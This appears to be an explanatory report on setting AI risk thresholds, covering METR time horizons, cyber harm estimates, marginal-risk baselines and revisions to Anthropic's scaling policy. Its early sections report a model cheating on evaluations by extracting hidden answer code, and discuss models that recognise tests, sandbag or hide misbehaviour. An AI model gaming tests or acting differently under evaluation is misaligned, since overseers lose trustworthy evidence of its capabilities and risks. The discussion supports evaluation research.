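Developers improve models fastest on tasks that a computer can mark, because they can automatically reward the model for each right answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Tasks that a computer can mark are also convenient for test designers, so scores may rise faster than general ability even when no developer tries to beat a particular threshold.

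In November 2026 METR published results on tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threshold for automated AI research based only on programming scores would not reflect this weakness.

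A model may also find a way to score well without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR estimated the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. If the acceptance threshold were a maximum of 50 hours, the model would have passed by the first method and failed by the other two.

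METR considered none of these figures robust. It used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This was sensible, but a rule based on the time estimate alone would have excluded that evidence. Counting cheating as failure is also less obviously right for some risks than for others. If the concern is hacking, a model that breaks into the answer key has demonstrated some of the relevant skill.

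### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are probably being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and considers this a problem for interpreting results. A model that behaves more carefully in tests than in ordinary use will appear safer than it is. A model could also hold back on a test of dangerous abilities and appear less capable than it is.

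The difficulty grows with capability because a better model is likely to be better at noticing that it is being tested. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, and it says evaluators can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems. On a threshold for the rate of observed misbehaviour, a model would appear to improve whether it misbehaved less or hid its misbehaviour better.

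### Time horizons and the loss of human baselines

Because individual tests saturate so quickly, METR created a measure that can in principle keep rising, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks and having the model attempt the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

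METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained, whereas most real work depends on knowledge of earlier conversations or an existing project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than what an experienced member of the team could. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. AISI uses 80% for its cybersecurity tasks and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reach that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

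Time horizons depend on human baselines, which measure how long people take to do the same tasks, and few long tasks have them. When METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 were at least eight hours long, but it had measured human times for only five of those. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work. By the time the experts finished, models might be able to do longer tasks.

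As a result, the estimates for the best models have become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months at the current rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, says the set of tasks was nearly saturated.

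The trend in AI time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. This uncertainty matters less to forecasters, who mostly need the trend, than to anyone enforcing a threshold, who needs to know whether a particular model is above or below 20 hours.

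Human baselines become even less useful when models match the people who set them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that models usually match or beat METR's skilled testers on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. An "expert level" threshold can show that a model has reached that level, but evaluators need another measure for progress beyond it. If no person can complete a task, there is no human completion time to compare with the model's.

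### How fast a fixed value ages

Kinniment and colleagues also found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At a steady rate of doubling, the growth over any period is:

growth = 2<sup>months ÷ doubling time</sup>

Horizons double 3.33 times in twelve months, so they grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. If a regulator set a threshold at 27 hours in November 2026, the best models would reach about 270 hours by November 2027 and 2,700 hours by November 2028, more than a year of full-time human work.

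Setting a higher threshold at the start makes it last only slightly longer. A threshold at four times the best model's horizon lasts for two doublings, or just over seven months, and one at ten times the horizon lasts for a year. If a rule took two years to agree, horizons would grow a hundredfold between the start of discussions and the date it came into force.

The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of the doubling time have changed quickly too. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity tasks was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. AISI then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than either trend implied.

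| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 102 times |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because AISI and METR use different tasks, and AISI's February estimates are for different success rates from METR's. But someone who planned in late 2025 for an eightfold increase over two years could now expect that much in less than 11 months. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and progress could slow. A tenfold longer horizon also doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, because a small increase in ability might greatly raise the risk of some harms, while a large one might not affect others.

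In July 2026, AISI estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading models on cybersecurity. That month one of them, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A model that nobody can withdraw may therefore soon reach a score that only the most capable model in the world had reached before.

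### When a fixed value keeps its meaning

A fixed threshold lasts best when it limits the harm itself. Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Those harms are just as bad when models are more capable. A limit on how many people a hiring tool may wrongly reject also keeps its meaning as models improve.

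Some test results also remain meaningful after the test can no longer be used to rank models. According to UK AISI and CAISI, completing the exercise The Last Ones indicates that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The result meant this for Mythos Preview in April and for Kimi K3 in July, and it will matter as long as companies have such networks. The exercise has no active defenders, so completing it is much weaker evidence that a model can attack well-protected targets.

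A failed run is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a larger budget, a better set-up or more attempts might have produced a success. The Last Ones therefore stays useful for longer as a threshold for triggering extra safeguards than as proof that a model below the threshold is safe. Every leading model may eventually cross that threshold, which would make it useless for comparing them but would not be a reason to remove the safeguards.

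As with the 99% refusal rate, the same success rate can correspond to different amounts of harm. Anterola and colleagues use The Last Ones as a stand-in for capability in a proposed cyber threshold. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted in a year, the probability that each succeeds, and the damage from each success. If falling prices led criminals to attempt more attacks, expected harm would rise without any change in the test score.

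## Can the limit be set on risk itself, as in aviation and nuclear power?

A test score can stay the same while the harm from an AI system grows, so an alternative is to set the limit on the harm itself. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants already do this with risk thresholds. The same kind of calculation works for AI, but much of the required data does not exist yet.

### Limits in older industries

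In US aviation, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, Koessler and colleagues report. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight-hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause such an accident, so they limited each failure to once in a billion hours.

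Nobody can confirm a rate that low by flying the aircraft. Being 95% confident would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, of flight without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. The calculation is wrong if the systems are not independent. In 1989, debris from a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10 at once. An AI developer who uses a second model to check the first has a similar problem, because one jailbreak may get past both.

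According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For example, a plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 is within the upper limit, but its operator must still adopt any further safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

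Some European transport rules require that a new system pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues describe this principle, called GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"). Regulators who apply it don't have to specify an acceptable number of deaths, but they do need to know how safe the existing system is.

These approaches work because the industries have good failure data, and their technology has well-defined uses and changes slowly. Aircraft parts have decades of failure records. An airliner carries people between airports, so engineers know roughly what it will go through, whereas a general-purpose model may write a poem in one conversation and code for a cyberattack in the next. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so last year's failure data still apply to it, but AI developers replace their best models within months.

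Participants at the OECD workshop on thresholds raised similar difficulties, but some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its thresholds. That is a fair reason not to wait for perfect data, but the first reactor designers could draw on experience with pumps and valves in other industries, and people setting thresholds for AI have less to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the incidents that attract attention over the most likely or most severe.

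### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds anyway. Their main argument is that people care about risk itself. A company restricts a model that can design a pathogen because of the deaths that might follow, and the number of deaths also depends on who wants to use the model and what stands in their way. Risk thresholds can also let a company measure different dangers in the same unit. A company with one threshold for knowledge of biology and another for hacking skill can't easily tell which is stricter. If it stated both as expected harm, it could compare them and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm.

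The main argument against setting the limit on risk itself is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Someone also has to decide how much death or damage is acceptable, and a company may be reluctant to put that decision in writing.

This is why Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, at least until the estimates improve. Suppose a company decides that a model may add no more than USD 100 million a year to losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It expects criminals to use the model in 10,000 extra attacks a year, and each success to cost USD 1 million. The highest acceptable success rate is then:

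100,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 1,000,000) = 1%

The company would look for the test score at which real attacks would succeed 1% of the time and make that score its capability threshold. If criminals in fact launched 100,000 extra attacks, a model with the same score would do ten times the harm.

Few companies have said how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' cyber thresholds generally lacked probabilities, though a few contained other numbers. Magic, a developer of coding models, set one threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of more than a twofold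 gain in productivity on important hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed that threshold.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues carried out the whole calculation for cyberattacks. They built on Murray, Barrett and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which first estimates the risk without AI and then adds the effect of AI. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected harm with the model (attempts × probability of success × harm per success) and subtract the expected harm without it. They add up these differences to get the harm due to AI, then multiply the total by an exposure factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, which lets anyone send requests to a model on the developer's computers, and 2 for releasing the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone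 run and alter a copy.

Their baseline is the worldwide cost of cybercrime, about USD 500 billion a year. They divide it among ten types of attack, from stolen passwords to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed at a cost of USD 4 million each:

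5,000 × 0.6 × USD 4 million = USD 12 billion

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of runs. Over all ten types of attack, the added harm under public access is about USD 67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with USD 1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. To reduce the added harm to USD 1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.0147).

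The table shows the added harm in billions of US dollars a year, for three estimates of what cybercrime costs without AI.

| Type of release | Baseline of 100 | Baseline of 500 | Baseline of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
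| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Estimated harm from public access is far above the USD 1 billion reference in every column, even with safety filters, while estimated harm from access for vetted customers is below it. The comparison is loose because the California figure applies to a single incident, and the estimates are annual totals made up mostly of small crimes.

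### How much the estimate can bear

The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. The baseline has better support because it comes from a review of 27 earlier estimates, but its 90% interval runs from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. For comparison, people reported USD 16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. All the results scale with the baseline, so the exposure a developer could allow ranges from 7.4% of the public-access level at the low end of the interval to 0.7% at the high end.

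The favourable result for vetted customers depends on exposure factors that nobody has measured. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting would remove 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers and 91% of the exposure to the most skilled, such as governments. If vetting left a little over three times as much exposure as they assume, the added harm would exceed USD 1 billion at the central baseline. An auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often criminals take over real customers' accounts and how often jailbreaks succeed.

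The estimate also sets the benefits of AI for defenders at zero, although a model that finds security flaws can help companies fix them. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. Defenders already use AI against these crimes. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from them, the total would fall to USD 43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, the total would fall to USD 18.25 billion, and the conclusion about public access would still hold.

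Another simplification makes the estimate too low. The calculation counts only the extra attacks, and it leaves existing criminals at their old success rate even though they could use the same model. In the ransomware example, that rate is 50%. If existing attackers also rose to 60%, the added harm would be:

(55,000 × 0.6 − 50,000 × 0.5) × USD 4 million = USD 32 billion

This is well over twice the original USD 12 billion. Making the same change for all six types of attack in which the model raises the success rate would raise their combined total from the paper's USD 67.65 billion to about USD 164 billion.

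The estimate barely changes with the model's test results, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone setting a threshold. If the model had failed every run of The Last Ones, the total would still be about USD 49.9 billion, because the assumptions about common crimes don't depend on that exercise. The USD 1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access whether a model completes the exercise most of the time or never.

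There would also be no way to check later whether a model had stayed within the limit, because an extra USD 1 billion is 0.2% of the central baseline, and the uncertainty in that baseline spans USD 900 billion. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can find out that an estimate was wrong by counting crashes.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer add safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. They do not propose the dollar figure as a threshold, and they say the trigger would stand even if the harm estimates changed. The risk calculation therefore explains why the trigger matters but does not determine where it lies.

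To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success always meets that requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of 0.3%. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on how many times testers run it. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross it about 40% of the time with ten runs and more than 99% of the time with a hundred.

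### Why biological weapons have no figure

Anterola and colleagues began the same calculation for biological weapons but stopped before giving a number. The base rate of successful attacks with sophisticated biological weapons is effectively zero, and nobody can observe how many people attempt one each year, how often they succeed or how many they kill. A poor estimate of ransomware losses will eventually conflict with the data, but experts who estimate the chance of a biological attack may never learn whether they were right.

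There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. An attacker would have to get through several stages, from planning to release, and the available tests mostly measure knowledge that helps with the early ones. Models already score near the maximum on some of these tests. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all the later stages, the overall chance of success is 1 in 2,000. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this to 1 in 1,000, which is the most that help with planning alone could achieve.

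This is only partly reassuring. An attacker may have several ways through a difficult stage. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 27%. Laboratory automation may also make the physical work easier.

Experiments with people can measure some of this. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams that used AI did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than teams that had only the internet. But the researchers scored each plan as a whole, so the results don't show which stages AI made easier. Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate AI's effect on each of the later, mostly physical stages, but these estimates do not exist yet. A simulation would combine them, and a developer would add safeguards if the chance of success rose by more than a set multiple, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulated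 results.

They don't estimate the harm from automating AI research, because it has no precedent. Instead, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times the past trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues suggest estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a more flexible method. The network is a diagram of connected variables, such as a model's skill, the number of attackers and the quality of a target's defences. The probabilities for each variable depend on the variables leading into it. Given new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities for the others.

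Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model writes phishing emails as well as a skilled criminal. Expert-level emails fool 5% of the people who receive them and ordinary ones fool 1%, so the expected rate is 1.8%. The model then passes a test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and weaker models pass 30% of the time. The chance that the model is at expert level becomes:

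(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

The expected rate rises to 2.7%. If the risk threshold were 2%, the test would have moved the model from below it to above it, and anyone could see which piece of evidence caused the change.

A network can combine test results with incident reports and expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues propose treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary set of data, so that real data can gradually outweigh it. A more confident expert's estimate counts as a larger set. Analysts can also vary one input at a time to see which matters most, or start from a bad outcome and work back to its likely causes.

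Anterola and colleagues' calculation lacks several of these features. It multiplies single values instead of ranges, and it treats types of attack as separate even though a stolen password can be the first step in a ransomware attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had already used Bayesian networks to model several kinds of cyberattack, starting from the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI.

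A better structure does not supply the missing data, though. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of intolerable AI harms to check a network against. Security companies' reports may exaggerate some threats because fear helps sell their products, and someone has to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes to keep estimates current by inferring risk from how a system behaves in use. It would also set a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component may contribute.

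Jackson and colleagues regard how much risk is intolerable as a question for society, and do not propose a threshold. They note that the people exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime usually have little influence over the companies that create the risk. Because a network produces a range of possible harms, a regulator would also have to specify whether the limit applies to the average or to a bad case, such as the worst 5% of outcomes.

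### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

All these methods estimate marginal risk by subtracting a baseline, so the result depends on which baseline they use. A new model could look very dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with a model a rival released the month before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they mean.

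Some companies use both kinds of baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

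Google DeepMind's 2025 framework combines baselines in a similar way. Its cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the framework also allows the company to justify a release by comparing the model's added risk with that of competitors' models. At both companies, a fixed baseline helps determine whether a model is dangerous, and a moving one can affect what the company does about it.

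A moving baseline allows risk creep, and the increases compound. If each release may add 10% to the risk of the last, the risk after n releases is:

starting risk × 1.1<sup>n</sup>

After eight releases, the risk is about 2.1 times the starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to this kind of exponential growth. GAMAB also compares new systems with existing ones, but it avoids this growth because it allows no increase in risk.

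The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. If that level were 1.5 times the starting risk, the first four releases in the example would be acceptable and the fifth would not. Anterola and colleagues take a similar precaution with their threshold for AI research by measuring the trend over a fixed past period. If they kept updating the trend, steady acceleration would raise it, and a model might never exceed it by enough to cross the threshold.

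Percentages can also hide the size of an increase. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With cybercrime at USD 500 billion a year, a 10% allowance would let a single model add USD 50 billion. They also see a danger in letting companies count the models they expect rivals to release, since each company could then act recklessly because it expected the others to.

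### Why compare with what already exists?

The case for using marginal risk is that a restriction is useless if it doesn't change what criminals can do. If anyone can download a model that helps with a certain kind of attack, withholding a second model with the same ability inconveniences honest users and stops few attackers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the use of marginal risk generally sensible and adds that it is usually easier to measure than total risk.

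*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to downloadable models. It argues that a model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to find. Models more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing before release, and models well behind them would get lighter checks.

The argument is strongest when nobody can withdraw the existing model. Once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, its abilities remain available whatever later developers do. The argument is weaker when the existing model is a rival's online service, because the rival could improve its safeguards or a regulator could order it to. If two companies each relaxed their safeguards because of the other, the public could end up worse off than if neither had made the comparison. Raman and colleagues also reject the argument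 when a developer justifies a new downloadable model by pointing to its own previous one, since the developer created that baseline.

A second model that is only as capable as the first can still add harm, because more people may attempt attacks if it is cheaper or easier to use.

A regulator could use marginal risk to decide whether restricting a particular model would reduce risk, and a fixed limit on total risk to decide whether the overall situation is acceptable. Total risk might exceed the limit because of models that are already free to download, while the next model adds almost no risk. Blocking that model would then achieve little, and the regulator would have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as by strengthening the networks that criminals attack.

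## What happened when companies' models approached the thresholds they had set?

Without reliable risk estimates, AI companies govern their models mainly with capability thresholds that they wrote themselves, often when no model was close to reaching them. A company could then show that a new model was well below a threshold without saying exactly where the threshold lay. In 2025 and 2026, the best models came close enough for the exact wording to matter. Anthropic's experience is the best documented, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023.

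### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about the models that would need them.

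The policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months and keep a sixfold margin of scaling between a model that passed and one that reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the margin because it thought the science of testing could not support such a precise figure, and it extended the testing interval to six months. It also admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, that some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin.

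In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The first policy would have required stronger safeguards for such models. Anthropic now thought that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify them, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, because such models might improve AI faster than anyone could assess the risks.

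In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

Two months later, Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution against chemical and biological weapons. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model's weights. Anthropic argued that a would-be weapon maker was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument is plausible, but the change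 also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

### A threshold that was hard to rule out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking that the model didn't need stronger ones. Because the thresholds directly affected release, misjudging whether a model had crossed one could have serious consequences.

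On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. The report gave outsiders some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, without Anthropic having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

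The evidence included a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

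METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had apparently reached the right answer with inadequate evidence, which is worrying because later models would come closer to the threshold.

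### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after its statement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The first of its three reasons was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models became available before such studies finished.

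Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the politics had turned against regulation. It added that one company might find it impossible to achieve the safeguards for its higher safety levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that the strictest security standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

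Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. The list for the industry is stricter. For instance, a developer whose models can automate AI research should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following that list on its own. Its own plans include a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

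The current policy has no threshold for automating entry-level research, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out. Its research threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add an earlier threshold with less demanding safeguards, which is roughly what AI R&D-4 had been.

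### What counts as doubling

Version 3.0 defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. It called the change minor, but the two readings correspond to very different levels of automation.

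The policy gives an example in which a year of ordinary progress combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means making two years of this progress in one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the rest:

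81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3<sup>3</sup>

Algorithms would therefore have to improve three times as fast as before. Research labour would have to increase by even more, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

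Under the other reading, AI would only have to double researchers' productivity. In the same model, algorithms would then improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only about 20% faster. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July 2026, in version 3.4. Under the July wording, AI progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. The trend also has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the old pace. This would not meet the threshold, because progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools but no faster than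 before.

The July revision made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision fits that purpose, because if AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well stay steady.

### The autumn of 2026

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next risk report, says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident, because models had saturated its best tests. The company had to rely more on measures of its own rate of progress. In the public version of the report, it estimated that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two.

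Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public wording understated the acceleration.

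METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that the company had already crossed what METR called its "early warning threshold" by that date. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

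METR also published a broader assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October. METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material, concluded that it had.

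Outsiders can't check the judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The measure METR could publish also depends on models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz reports that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

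Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings for investors record how its position changed:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past until afterwards |
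| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling it either observes or expects, and the November determination relied on an expected one.

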